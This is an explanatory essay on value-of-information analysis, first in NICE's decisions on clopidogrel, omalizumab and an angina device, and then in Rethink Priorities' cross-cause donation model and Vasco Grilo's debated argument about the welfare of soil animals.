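In 2004 NICE recommended adding clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, to aspirin for up to 12 months in patients with a type of acute heart disease who were at moderate to high risk. Claxton and colleagues looked again at that decision, using a later version of the model. The table gives their results per patient, with a QALY valued at £20,000.

| Clopidogrel added to aspirin | Cost | QALYs | Net benefit in QALYs | Chance of being best |
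|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £19,502 | 8.062 | 7.087 | 20% |
| 1 month | £19,598 | 8.081 | 7.101 | 8% |
| 3 months | £19,712 | 8.093 | 7.108 | 2% |
| 6 months | £19,860 | 8.107 | 7.114 | 18% |
| 12 months | £20,127 | 8.122 | 7.115 | 52% |

Twelve months of treatment has the highest net benefit, but there is an almost even chance that it is the wrong choice. Over ten years, treating all eligible patients for 12 months would gain a net 14,786 QALYs compared with aspirin alone, but only 495 compared with treating them for six months. Perfect information would be worth 5,194 QALYs, or £104 million.

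Most of that value comes from one input, the drug's effect on the risk of death. The best estimate was a 7% reduction. Learning the true effect would be worth 4,433 QALYs, mostly because the drug may not reduce deaths at all, in which case aspirin alone would be best. Learning the true costs would be worth 547 QALYs, and learning patients' quality of life only 15.

When NICE approved the drug, it recommended research into how long treatment should last. Claxton and colleagues estimated that learning whether the effect on deaths changes with the length of treatment was worth only 85 QALYs, so it was more useful to find out whether the drug prevents deaths at all.

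Answering that question would take a randomised trial, which would probably be impossible once every patient could have the drug. Approving the drug at once gains 14,786 QALYs. If NICE had instead withheld approval until a trial removed all doubt, and patients arrived evenly over ten years, the gain would be 14,786 + 5,194 = 19,980 QALYs, multiplied by the share of the ten years left after the trial. The two gains are equal when that share is 74%, which means a wait of 2.6 years. A trial worth only half as much as perfect information would have to report within 1.5 years. These figures leave out the cost of the trial and the benefit to the patients in it, but few trials large enough to measure deaths finish that quickly. Approving the drug was therefore probably right, even if it ruled out the most valuable study.

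NICE's request for research on omalizumab, an asthma drug, is harder to justify by this method. In 2010 it refused the drug for children aged 6 to 11 and recommended a trial. At its price then, the drug cost almost £94,000 per QALY, and it was never cost-effective in the simulations of Claxton and colleagues. More evidence could not have changed the decision, so a trial had no value for that decision. For the children at highest risk, perfect information was worth about 11 QALYs at most. A large price cut would have made research more valuable, because the decision would then have depended on the drug's true effect.

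### Costs that cannot be recovered

Claxton and colleagues also studied a machine that treats angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart. A research funder had commissioned an assessment of the machine, but NICE never considered it. The treatment cost £19,391 per QALY, just below the £20,000 limit. Its expected gain over ten years was only 1,405 QALYs, while perfect information was worth 9,287. By the same calculation as for clopidogrel, the NHS could wait more than eight years for perfect information and still gain more QALYs than by adopting the treatment immediately.

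Waiting also avoids costs that the NHS could not get back. The machines account for 19% of the total cost, and the NHS would still have them if a trial showed that the treatment did not work. The rest of the spending carries a similar risk, because the NHS pays for each patient's treatment at the start and the benefits take about 14 years to make up for it. Angina is a long-term condition, so many patients could have the treatment later if the evidence is good. Patients with an acute heart problem cannot wait for clopidogrel in the same way. Claxton and colleagues therefore argue that approval only in research can be right even when a trial could continue after full approval, as long as NICE takes into account the patients who would die or get worse while waiting.

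### When approval stops the research

Approval makes research harder. Doctors are reluctant to assign patients at random to go without a treatment that NICE has endorsed, and the manufacturer has little to gain from a study that might show its product to be worse than people think. NICE could threaten to withdraw approval if the manufacturer does not do the promised research, but Claxton and colleagues doubt that anybody would believe the threat. Without a study, NICE would have the same evidence at the review as when it approved the treatment, so patients could fairly ask why they were losing it.

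Approving a treatment only for use in research puts more pressure on the manufacturer, because it allows very few sales. The company can accept that, cut its price, or do the research before it launches the product. A price cut makes approval more attractive because patients gain more from having the treatment now and there is usually less doubt left for research to resolve. But a drug that might do harm may need a trial even if it is free.

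Approval only in research, like the trials of chlorinated water, can mean withholding a treatment that is probably better. Claxton and colleagues reply that it leaves some patients better off than outright refusal would, and nobody worse off. Compared with full approval, it harms the patients who go without. But if the treatment turns out not to be cost-effective, full approval harms other NHS patients, whose care the money would have paid for. Claxton and colleagues accept that it is unfair for access to depend on living near a trial, and say that the value of the research has to outweigh this unfairness.

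Evidence can also fail to change what people do. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, a guide for researchers who run trials, separates the value of more research from the value of putting existing results into practice. For phone calls reminding people to join a trial, it puts the value of more research at zero and the value of implementation at about 342 per 1,000 trial participants. The evidence that the calls work is already good enough, so the gain would come from getting more trial teams to make them.

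### How far the methods are used today

NICE can still approve a treatment only for use in research. *Approaches used to model patient and carer health-related quality of life* (2026) lists this among NICE's possible recommendations, along with funding through the Cancer Drugs Fund and "managed access" agreements for other drugs, both of which let patients have a treatment while researchers collect more data. NICE has also introduced early value assessments for promising devices and diagnostic tests. According to *Methods used in early value assessments for nice* (2025), these assessments cover whether the NHS should use a product while the evidence is incomplete, and which gaps in the evidence matter most.

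Formal calculations of the value of more information are much less common than these schemes. In 2018, *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* reviewed a small number of NICE's cancer drug decisions. The reviewers found estimates of the probability that a drug was cost-effective, but little sign of these calculations, although NICE's guide describes the method. The review relied on NICE's published summaries, so committees may have discussed the question in other terms.

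Other countries have taken up parts of the approach. York reported in 2013 that an American institute set up to fund comparisons of treatments was using these principles to choose among research topics. *Revised methods guide for economic evaluation studies of health technologies in Portugal* (2026) describes Portugal's new rules for companies that ask the state to pay for their products. A company has to list the main sources of uncertainty and the further evidence that would be most useful when its contract is reviewed. The authorities can then formally ask it to collect that evidence.

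## Human health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk: comparing across causes

NICE can rank treatments because they all improve human health. A donor choosing between mosquito nets, better conditions for hens and pandemic prevention has no agreed unit for comparing them, partly because people have different values. Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research organisation that advises donors, released a model in 2023 that puts all three on one scale. In May 2026 it opened the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a newer model to divide donors' money among causes.

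### What goes into the models

The 2023 model covers global health, farmed animals and existential risk, the risk of human extinction. It runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing 150,000 values for each input, and reports results in DALYs averted per $1,000. If a campaign has a 30% chance of failing, it achieves nothing in about 30% of the draws. A simpler model would cut every result by 30%, which gives the same average but doesn't show the risk of achieving nothing. To compare animals with people, the model calculates an animal's moral weight by multiplying its suffering by the probability that it can feel anything and by an estimate of how intensely it can feel.

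Vasco Grilo, a reader, listed the averages that the model's default settings gave.

| Option | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 2 |
| Stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter | 10 |
| GiveWell's funding threshold at the time | 21 |
| Reducing ammonia in shrimp ponds | 397 |
| Campaigns to get hens out of cages | 714 |
| A small project against misuse of AI | 269,000 |

Derek Shiller, who wrote the overview of the model, replied that readers should put very little trust in the defaults, because the team had failed to agree on them. The figures for existential risk are the least stable. If the model includes the distant future, the average of 150,000 draws can be positive in one run and negative in the next, and it settles only after billions of draws. The simulation also draws each input independently, but if the projects most likely to backfire also had the most future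 lives at stake, their average could become strongly negative.

The newer model adds explicit "worldviews". Each is a set of moral weights, an attitude to risk and a weight for each of six future periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away. At launch, Rethink Priorities (2026) used 14 worldviews and gave each a credence, its probability of being right. Five of them, with 30% of the total credence, ignore everything more than 100 years away. Under a given worldview, each kind of benefit that a fund produces adds this much to the fund's score:

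moral weight × sum over periods of (effect in the period × weight of the period)

The model then combines the worldviews, using several methods, and allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the score of any fund that received money. At launch, 46% went to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which makes grants for farmed and wild animals. The rest went to global health (GiveWell's grants and a fund against lead poisoning) and to funds that work on pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. Rethink Priorities' *Cross cause fund our first distribution round* reports that the cross-cause fund has paid out more than $700,000.

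### Facts and values

A study could narrow some of the inputs. The fund estimates that a dollar helps 10 hens, with a range of 3.6 to 29. Laura Duffy, one of the researchers, got this figure by averaging two sources. One was an outside evaluator's estimate for a leading campaign group, 11 hens per dollar with a range of 2 to 44. The other was the group's own figure of 2 hens, which Duffy multiplied by 6 to 15 because campaigns bring reforms forward by years, then cut by 70% because new money probably does less than past money. Duffy called the 70% a rough guess. Better records from the campaigns could replace much of this guesswork.

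Donors cannot learn from a study how much to mind the risk of achieving nothing. Other questions, such as how long humanity will last, are factual, but researchers cannot answer them today.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* illustrates how much a donor's attitude to risk can matter. In its example, a risk-neutral donor with $10 million cares only about people, including those in the far future. All the money goes to Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention fund, because it scores 1.12 × 10³¹ and GiveWell scores 20,024. Nearly all of Sentinel Bio's score comes from future generations, even though the donor gives only a tenth of full weight to anything more than 500 years away.

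If the donor is sceptical of the best outcomes and gives them less weight, with nothing else changed, the whole $10 million goes to GiveWell. Outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile keep their full weight, which then falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero at the 99.9th. GiveWell's score barely changes, at 19,796, but Sentinel Bio's becomes −5.18 × 10²⁹ because the most likely far-future effect in the simulations is slightly harmful.

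The table compares this change with others. Its first row applies the range for hens helped per dollar to the 2023 average of 714.

| Input | Change | Result | Could a study settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens helped per dollar | 3.6 to 29 | Cage-free campaigns avert 260 to 2,070 DALYs per $1,000, always above GiveWell's 21 | Largely |
| Value that AI will take away from work on other causes | 40% to 90% | Animal welfare's share hardly changes | Not in advance |
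| Years for which preventing a catastrophe matters | 100–1,000 to 10,000–100,000 | Existential-risk projects go from level with the best animal projects to 5 to 100 times better | No |
| Weight on the best 2.5% of outcomes | Full to almost none | $10 million moves from Sentinel Bio to GiveWell | Partly |
| Moral weight of a chicken in a worldview with 40% credence | 0 to 0.4 | $40 million of $100 million moves from global health to animals | Partly |

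The inputs that a study could settle change the ranking least. A hen's moral weight would have to be 34 times lower than the default to bring cage-free campaigns down to GiveWell's threshold. Estimates of hens helped per dollar vary far less than that, but people's moral weights do differ that much. The Donor Compass, a quiz that runs the fund's model on a donor's own answers, gives a shrimp 0.1% of a human's weight if the donor thinks animals matter much less than humans. Grilo points out that weighting by number of neurons would make this about a thousand times lower still. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* describes beliefs about moral weights, risk and the far future as "at least as important" as cost-effectiveness.

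The one exception is the split between the funds for pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, which depends heavily on the factual question of how much each threat contributes to the total risk of extinction. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* assigns lower confidence to this part of the allocation than to the rest.

Facts and values are also harder to separate than the table suggests. A donor might ignore the best 2.5% of outcomes because they dislike long shots, or because such extreme results probably come from errors in the model. The second reason is a judgement about evidence, much like GiveWell's discount for deworming. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now has one setting for distrust of extreme results and another for risk. It also separates the probability that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does. A risk-averse donor may treat a chicken that has a 50% chance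 of feeling pain differently from one that certainly feels half as much as a human, because helping the first might achieve nothing.

In a 2023 Rethink Priorities report, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy tested several kinds of risk aversion. Cage-free campaigns did more than ten times as much good as mosquito nets under almost all of them. Existential-risk projects were much more sensitive to risk aversion. A risk-neutral person choosing between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000 takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. By one of Duffy's measures, somebody who would insist on at least 3% should fund none of the existential-risk projects in the report.

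### Spreading the money

A donor who doesn't want to bet on one answer, or wait for research, can divide the money among causes. The fund's defenders give three reasons for doing so: diminishing returns, risk aversion and fairness between moral views.

Falling returns are the least controversial reason to split a budget. The risk-neutral donor gives all of a $10 million budget to Sentinel Bio, but divides $100 million between Sentinel Bio ($60 million) and a nuclear weapons fund ($40 million). Each fund pays for its best projects first, so later money does less good.

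Risk aversion can also be a reason to split a budget. Suppose two unrelated projects each have a 50% chance of success, and a successful project does 20 units of good with the whole budget or 10 with half of it. Funding one project leaves a 50% chance of achieving nothing, while splitting the budget between them cuts that to 25%. The average is 10 units either way. The fund's model doesn't capture this benefit because it scores each fund separately. In its worked examples, risk aversion changes which fund gets the $10 million but never divides the money.

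The argument from fairness applies to donors who are unsure which moral view is right. Suppose a donor gives 80% credence to the sceptical view and 20% to the risk-neutral one. If each view controls a share of the money equal to its credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. If the donor instead averages the scores, weighted by credence, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still enormous. With these figures, Sentinel Bio would still get everything if the donor were 95% sure of the sceptical view, but at 96% the average turns negative and GiveWell gets everything.

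The fund gives most weight to methods that avoid such jumps, especially Nash bargaining. This method chooses the split that maximises the product of each view's gain, with each gain raised to the power of the view's credence. If one view values only fund G and the other only fund S, the donor maximises:

G's share^0.8 × S's share^0.2

The product is largest when G gets 80% and S gets 20%. Multiplying every score under one view by 10³¹ multiplies the product by a constant, so it doesn't change the best split or give that view more influence.

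A donor who maximises expected value would reply that only falling returns justify splitting donations. If the next dollar is expected to do the most good in one fund, sending it elsewhere is expected to do less, however uncertain the estimates are. On this view, risk aversion protects the donor from feeling they achieved nothing, but on average it doesn't help the people and animals in need. Fairness doesn't justify a split either, because donors owe fairness to people rather than to moral views.

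The reply is strong against the argument from risk, at least for a donor whose gift is one of many. It is weaker against the argument from fairness, because it assumes that the donor can put the scores from different moral views on one scale. That is fairly easy in the example, where both views value human lives equally and differ only about risk. But there is no agreed way to convert between the scores of a view based on suffering and one based on duties. Under the usual method of averaging, the view with the largest numbers then determines the result, even if the donor thinks that view is very unlikely to be right.

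Falling returns also explain little about the fund's own payments. It divides $700,000 according to a plan for $200 million, and few of its recipients would run out of good projects after $700,000. The fund answers that each gift is part of a "megadonor" made up of everybody's contributions. This reasoning holds if other donors follow roughly the same plan. If they don't, a small gift does the most good in whichever fund is furthest below its planned share.

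### What the critics say

In a comment on the launch, Nick Laing worried most about who built the model. Laing had asked Claude, an AI model, to rank the researchers' interests from their published work, and the ranking showed a strong leaning towards animals and catastrophic risks. By Laing's account, half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, two had helped to produce the moral weights, and nobody had a special interest in global health. Laing also noted that the organisation's chief executive used to help manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund.

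Marcus Davis, the chief executive, replied that the people on Laing's list were not the main contributors. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began as a global health researcher, and Davis had once started a global health charity. Colleagues who work on global health had commented on the assumptions. Davis said that people from every cause had complained that the team favoured other causes, and he asked critics to point to specific inputs they thought were wrong, since all the inputs are public.

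Laing had some reason to pick those names. The fund's website says that its project team comes mostly from two groups, and Laing's list matched one of them, the Rethink Priorities Worldview Investigations Team. Davis's request for specific errors is a fair test of an input such as hens helped per dollar, but a poor test of the credences in the 14 worldviews, which no evidence could show to be wrong. Those credences are among the inputs that matter most, so the team's leanings matter more here than they would at GiveWell. Publishing the inputs lets a donor with other views rerun the model, but the only real check on the defaults would be for a second team to build its own model, which Davis said he would welcome.

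Chris Leong doubted that 46% should go to animal welfare when AI might transform the world. The fund had already cut the estimated value of all work outside AI by 40% to allow for this. Davis said he chose 40% using his own judgement and informal conversations with several people, including some at AI companies. He added that a 90% cut would not send much more money to AI projects, because their share also depends on attitudes to risk. Another commenter objected to the 60% credence in consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. The fund acknowledges that its versions of other moral theories are rough proxies. Grilo also criticised the fund for leaving out effects on soil animals, which could outweigh the benefits to hens.

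### What research on values might be worth

Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of the resources that effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their money and time) spent on setting priorities in 2025 went to comparing interventions across causes. The organisation does this kind of research and asks for donations to fund it, so it has an interest in the figure looking low. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't prove that the research is neglected, because that also depends on whether the research can change people's minds.

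The value of such research depends on what the donor already believes. Suppose cage-free campaigns avert 714 DALYs per $1,000 if hens matter as much as the 2023 model assumes, and nothing if they don't, while a global health programme averts 21 for certain. The donor is risk-neutral, has $200 million and could spend all of it on either.

| Donor's credence that hens matter | Best choice now | Average now | Average with perfect information | Most that research could be worth |
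|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Hens | 571 | 575 | $1.5 million |
| 3% | Hens, barely | 21.4 | 41.8 | $97 million |

A donor who is fairly sure that hens matter would lose little by being wrong, because the alternative does so much less good. The donor at 3% is almost indifferent between the options, and so would gain a great deal from finding out whether hens matter. Real research wouldn't settle the question, but a study with a 20% chance of raising that donor's credence to 9%, and that otherwise lowered it to 1.5%, would still be worth up to $55 million. These sums are considerably too high, because they assume that the campaigns could use $200 million without falling returns.

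Research on attitudes to risk is harder to value. Surveys can show what people prefer, but not which attitude is correct, if any is. Duffy chose levels of risk aversion partly from a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted more than a 5% chance of saving 1,000 people before they would give up the certainty of saving 10. If an argument persuades the donor with $10 million to become sceptical and move the money to GiveWell, the move loses almost all the expected good by the donor's old standard but avoids harm by the new one. The gain can't be measured until the donor decides which standard to use.

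The fund's case for modelling contains an arithmetic mistake. The fund argues that when donors are allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, an improvement of 0.001% could justify spending $1 million on a model. But 0.001% of $200 million is only $2,000. To justify $1 million, the model would have to improve the use of that money by about 0.5%. That is still a small improvement for a choice between causes that may differ by a factor of 30, but the fund has moved only $700,000 so far, too little for a 0.5% improvement to justify a $1 million model.

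Grilo suggested that the fund recommend research, such as further work on moral weights, to reduce the main uncertainties. Duffy replied that none of the options in the model is research of this kind, though the team hopes to add some. The 2023 model did include a module for valuing research projects, but it covered only projects to improve work on global health and animal welfare. The module subtracted the good the same money would have done elsewhere.

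## Soil animals: when the sign of the effect is unknown

Vasco Grilo's complaint that the Cross-Cause Fund leaves out soil animals is part of a longer argument he has developed since May 2025, mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum. Almost any programme changes how much land people farm, which changes how many tiny animals live in the soil. There are so many of these animals that this side effect may be far larger than the intended effect, and nobody knows whether it is good or bad. The forum's *Soil invertebrates* topic page lists 27 posts, 19 of them by Grilo, so the case rests mainly on one person's calculations, which some readers have disputed.

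### From one dollar to five billion animals

The world's soil holds about 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes (worms usually less than a millimetre long), or around 54 billion per person. It also holds about 10¹⁹ arthropods, mostly mites and small wingless relatives of insects called springtails.

Grilo (2025), in *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?*, compares two uses of a dollar. One is the Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative, which supplies electrical stunners so that farmed shrimp suffer less when they are killed. The other is a fund run by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which supports health policies such as taxes on sugary drinks. Grilo links the health fund to soil animals in five steps.

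1. A dollar given to GiveWell's top charities adds about 0.016 years of human life. Grilo takes the health fund to be 12 times as good, which makes 0.19 years.
2. People in low-income countries use about 8,700 square metres of farmland each, so the dollar adds about 1,640 square metres of farmland for a year. He later lowered this to 1,290.
3. Farmland holds about 3.9 million fewer soil animals per square metre than the wild land it replaces. The dollar therefore removes about 5.07 billion animal-years of life.
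4. A nematode has about 240 neurons and a human 86 billion. Grilo takes the square root of that ratio as the nematode's weight, so 19,000 nematodes count as much as one human.
5. He assumes that the average soil animal's life is bad, at −25% of the value of a fully happy life for its species.

About 98% of the animals are nematodes, so their share of the gain, in QALYs per dollar, is:

4.97 billion × 0.0000528 × 0.25 ≈ 65,600

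The other soil animals bring the total to 70,600 QALYs per dollar. The shrimp programme helps about 15,000 shrimp per dollar, and Grilo values the benefit to each at roughly half a day of healthy human life, for a total of 20.6 QALYs. He therefore claims that the health fund changes soil animals' welfare about 3,430 times as much per dollar as the shrimp programme improves shrimp welfare.

Even the smaller of the two totals is in dispute. Rethink Priorities' 2023 model gave 10 DALYs per $1,000 for stunning shrimp, about 1/2,000 of Grilo's figure.

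### Weighing a worm by its neurons

A square root is a power of 0.5, and Grilo considers any power from 0 to 2 reasonable. At 0, every animal counts as much as a human, and at 1, an animal's weight is proportional to its number of neurons. The table applies four powers to the nematodes in the calculation above and to the shrimp.

| Power | Nematodes that count as much as one human | Effect on nematodes, QALYs per dollar | Effect on shrimp, QALYs per dollar | Ratio |
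|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.188 | 41 | 31 million | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 19,000 | 66,000 | 21 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 360 million | 3.5 | 0.02 | 175 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.5 |

The ratio of nematodes to shrimp varies less than the other columns because shrimp also have few neurons. Comparisons with people vary far more. In November 2025 Grilo preferred a power of 0.5, and estimated that GiveWell's top charities affect soil animals 610,000 times as much as they help people. In 2026 he preferred a power of 1, and his estimate fell to about 42 times. Across all the powers he considers reasonable, the figure ranges from about 0.00001 to 11 billion.

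One reader, Tristan Katz, asked why Grilo used neurons at all, since an earlier Rethink Priorities report had found no good evidence that neuron counts predict the capacities that matter for welfare. Grilo defends the choice by saying that raising neuron counts to the power of 0.188 roughly reproduces Rethink Priorities' weights, giving a shrimp 7.4% of a human's weight compared with their 8%. But those weights don't cover animals much simpler than shrimp, and a nematode has less than 1/300 as many neurons as a shrimp. Bob Fischer, who edited the book containing the weights, suspects that the probability of feeling anything drops sharply somewhere between the two.

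Grilo's argument is stronger for ants and termites, which have more neurons than shrimp, so a donor who cares about shrimp can't dismiss them as too simple. Together they outnumber farmed shrimp by about 650,000 to one. If only animals with at least as many neurons as shrimp count, and the power is 0.19, producing most animal foods still affects ants and termites over 1,000 times as much as it affects the farmed animals. Shrimp farming, however, affects them only about half as much as it affects the shrimp.

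### Why the sign is unknown

More farmland does good if it reduces the number of animals with bad lives or increases the number with good lives. In the other two cases it does harm.

Grilo had thin evidence that these animals' lives are bad. In May 2025 he asked Gemini, an AI model, how the average nematode, mite and springtail fares, and all three answers were negative. He put a wide range around each answer, which gave a 59% chance that nematodes have bad lives, 56% for mites and 55% for springtails. A reader who put the same question to ChatGPT got three positive answers. Grilo replied that he trusted nobody's estimates much and that his conclusions would hold for any clearly negative value. A positive value would reverse those conclusions.

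The evidence that farming reduces the number of soil animals is firmer for mites and springtails than for nematodes. *Underground wildlife is slow to recover from soil damage*, an article by Ashworth for the Natural History Museum in London, reports a study that found much smaller populations of soil species in croplands and plantations than elsewhere. Grilo had similar data for mites and springtails in different habitats, but none in a usable form for nematodes, so he multiplied the arthropod figures by about 50. Nematodes make up 93% of his estimated effect, so most of it depends on the assumption that they respond to farming as mites and springtails do. Studies that counted nematodes directly suggest that farmland can hold more or fewer than the forest or grassland it replaces.

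Farming may also change how well the animals live. A reader named Shloka pointed out that intensive farming seems to favour fast-breeding nematodes, which probably have worse lives than slow-breeding ones. Suppose a plot of wild land holds 5 million animals with a welfare of −0.1 each, and the farm that replaces it holds 2 million with a welfare of −0.3 each. The farm has fewer animals but more total suffering, 600,000 units compared with 500,000.

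### From a best guess to research first

Grilo began by acting on his best guess. *Animal farming impacts soil nematodes, mites, and springtails hugely more than directly affected animals?*, which he published on 28 June 2025, recommends donating to the health fund and rates it as about 20 times as cost-effective as the shrimp programme. It also argues that campaigns against eating animal products tend to do harm because they shrink farmland. By November, the ratio had risen from 20 to 3,430, mainly because he had changed the weights. His estimate for the shrimp programme fell from about 640 to 20.6 QALYs per dollar, while his estimate for the health fund rose about fivefold.

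On 26 October he went further in *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?*, which recommends eating more beef. A kilogram of beef takes up 326 square metres of farmland for a year, more than any other food he studied. He estimated that each kilogram adds about three days of a cow's life and removes 1.4 billion years of soil animals' lives. He rated the health fund about 27 times as cost-effective as buying beef, and ranked research on whether soil animals' lives are good or bad above both.

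Readers objected to this ranking. Guillaume Reho argued that the research would show whether the other two options help or harm, so it was too early to recommend either. Nick Laing said that people can't switch from campaigning against meat to campaigning for huge farms because of one rough calculation. Grilo agreed that constant switching would waste money, and gave this as a reason to prefer research.

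On 4 November Grilo wrote that he was now very unsure whether farmland raises or lowers the number of soil animals. On 15 November he recommended research instead of any change in land use, and on 17 November he said that he recommended only research. On 12 January 2026 he also changed the research question. He now agreed with another reader, Jim Buhler, that he had been too confident in comparing species, and made it his priority to find out how the welfare of different organisms compares with that of humans.

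### Can a donor just ignore the soil?

Donors can choose wrongly if they count only the effects they understand, as many would prefer to do. Grilo gives the example of an act that is certain to prevent one hour of suffering, but also has a 10% chance of preventing 5 million hours and a 10% chance of causing 15 million. On average the act causes about a million hours of suffering, but a donor who counted only the certain hour would favor it.

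The example works because it supplies the probabilities. If both large outcomes were 10 million hours, they would cancel out and the certain hour would determine the result. Fischer denies that anyone can assign meaningful probabilities of this kind to mites or nematodes. He prefers to work on animals for which there is some direct evidence, such as flies and farmed shrimp. Grilo thinks people can always assign a rough probability, and that leaving out soil animals amounts to assuming that the effect on them is close to zero.

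Other readers thought the conclusions discredited the method. One said that it would swing between destroying nature and destroying humanity with each new piece of evidence. Riccardo Zucco compared eating more beef to pushing a man off a bridge to stop a train without knowing whether there is anybody on the track. Grilo replied that nobody has to harm farm animals to expand farmland, because campaigns to get hens out of cages probably expand it too. He also rejects the suggestion that his argument favours paving the Earth. At $42.50 per square metre, a dollar's worth of concrete would remove about 121,000 soil animals, so it would have to last about 42,000 years to match the health fund. (Grilo says 983 years, but he divided by the number of animals under a whole square metre.)

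These replies deal with the particular examples, but they don't remove the worry that a method is unreliable if its advice reverses whenever a guess moves from just above 50% to just below it.

Buhler suggested looking for programmes that barely affect farmland. Stunning shrimp is one of the best candidates, because it changes only how the animals die. But if stunning raises the price a little, some people will buy farmed fish instead, which takes more farmland to produce. On Grilo's November weights, stunning a kilogram of shrimp is worth 0.136 QALYs, and replacing that kilogram with fish changes soil animals' welfare by 364 QALYs. The effect on soil animals is therefore larger than the benefit to shrimp if customers switch for more than about one kilogram in 2,700.

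### What an answer would be worth

Suppose the health fund does either 70,600 units of good per dollar or 70,600 units of harm, while the shrimp programme reliably does 20.6 units of good. A donor thinks there is a 59% chance that soil animals' lives are bad and, separately, a 70% chance that farming lowers their numbers. The chance that the health fund does good is then:

0.59 × 0.70 + 0.41 × 0.30 = 53.6%

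The average is about 5,100 units per dollar, so a risk-neutral donor should choose the health fund despite the weak evidence. The table shows how well this donor would do by first learning the answer to one or both questions, and then funding the shrimp programme if the health fund looks harmful.

| What the donor learns | Average good per dollar | Most that the answer is worth, as a share of the budget |
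|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,100 | |
| Whether farming lowers numbers | 8,900 | 43% |
| Whether the lives are bad | 16,700 | 70% |
| Both | 37,900 | 87% |

The two answers together are worth more than twice the sum of their separate values. Counting soil animals is the easier study and is worth the least. A count would be worth nothing to a donor who thought good and bad lives equally likely, because a fall in numbers would be as likely to be bad as good. But some donors care mainly about preventing suffering and see no value in creating extra happy lives. They would want fewer soil animals whether the average life was good or bad, so a count could nearly settle the question for them.

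These ceilings are so high that they are a poor guide to which research to fund. Suppose the donor thinks the health fund is exactly 50% likely to do good, and a study gives the right answer 50.02% of the time, so it is practically indistinguishable from a coin toss. A favourable result would still raise the fund's average from 0 to 28 units, above the shrimp programme's 20.6, so the study is worth about 16% of the budget. In the earlier example of options A and B, a trial that was right 55% of the time was worthless because the alternative was nearly as good. Here the alternative is so small relative to the fund's possible good or harm that even very weak evidence can change the decision.

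A donor whose belief is a range, say from 40% to 70%, would need much stronger evidence, enough to move the whole range above or below 50%.

### Could a study give the answer?

In *What would you do to increase the welfare of sentient soil animals* (December 2025), Grilo asked readers how they would help soil animals and microbes if nothing else could feel. Henry Howard replied that even with a billion dollars he wouldn't know where to begin finding out whether soil microbes are sentient or whether their lives are good. Grilo proposed reviewing the evidence of sentience in soil animals, as Rethink Priorities has done for larger ones, and recording how the animals spend their lives, including how long they spend feeding, mating, being ill and being eaten. Howard answered that somebody who knew all this about nematodes still wouldn't know how their suffering compares with ours, which Grilo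 called a great point.

Howard's objection bears more on the size of the effect than on its sign. To learn whether a nematode's life is good, a researcher needs to weigh its pleasures against its pains, but not to compare them with a human's. Records of how the nematode spends its time aren't enough to do this. If it feeds for ten days and takes ten minutes to die, its life is good only if dying is less than 1,440 times as bad per minute as feeding is good. It is hard to see what observation would reveal the actual ratio.

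The soil contains about 3 × 10²⁹ bacteria and similar organisms, around 600 million for every nematode. Grilo accepts that the effects on these microbes might outweigh those on soil animals. If they do, even a programme that certainly helped nematodes could do harm overall.

Fischer and Mal Graham make most of the grant decisions at the Arthropoda Foundation, which funds research on the welfare of insects and similar animals. Fischer roughly estimates that decent evidence on one of eight standard criteria for sentience in a single species could easily cost several hundred thousand dollars, and that evidence allowing conclusions about soil animals in general would cost several million. He would be willing to run a round of grants on soil animals' sentience for $100,000, or on the welfare of ants or termites for $50,000.

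Grilo recommends the research without estimating its value, but the figures for the donor in the table allow an estimate. If $3 million of research answered both questions with certainty, it would pay for itself by redirecting about $465,000. The Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds research on wild animals, had granted roughly that much to all its invertebrate projects by November 2025. The obstacle is therefore whether research can determine if the animals' lives are good or bad. If it can only determine how many animals there are, it would have to redirect about $4 million to pay for itself.

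It is also unclear who would redirect money because of effects on soil animals. Grilo expects charities to find it very hard to justify a programme on those grounds. He suggests looking among already popular programmes for those that help soil animals most. GiveWell's grants could affect far more farmland than any animal charity's, but GiveWell doesn't count effects on soil animals.

Few projects were ready to fund when Grilo made his case. He knew of two unpublished proposals, one of which would probably start in 2026. The Animal Welfare Fund said it would welcome applications, and he urged it to seek them out. Most of the Arthropoda Foundation's money was meant for work on farmed insects and shrimp. Fischer defends studying these animals first, because the studies bring improvements now and develop methods that researchers will need for smaller animals. Grilo still thinks some money should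 go directly to soil animals, but in 2026 he recommended donating to the Arthropoda Foundation.

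## Unpredictable long-run effects: whether research can help at all

Grilo came to favour research on soil animals because he couldn't tell whether other programmes helped or harmed them. Programmes for people also have side effects that could be good or bad, and some last for centuries. When a mosquito net saves a child in Uganda, GiveWell counts the child's life and the higher income that may follow, but not the child's descendants or any effect of foreign-funded health care on the country's politics. Such effects could add up to far more than one life, and no study can run long enough to observe them.

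### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

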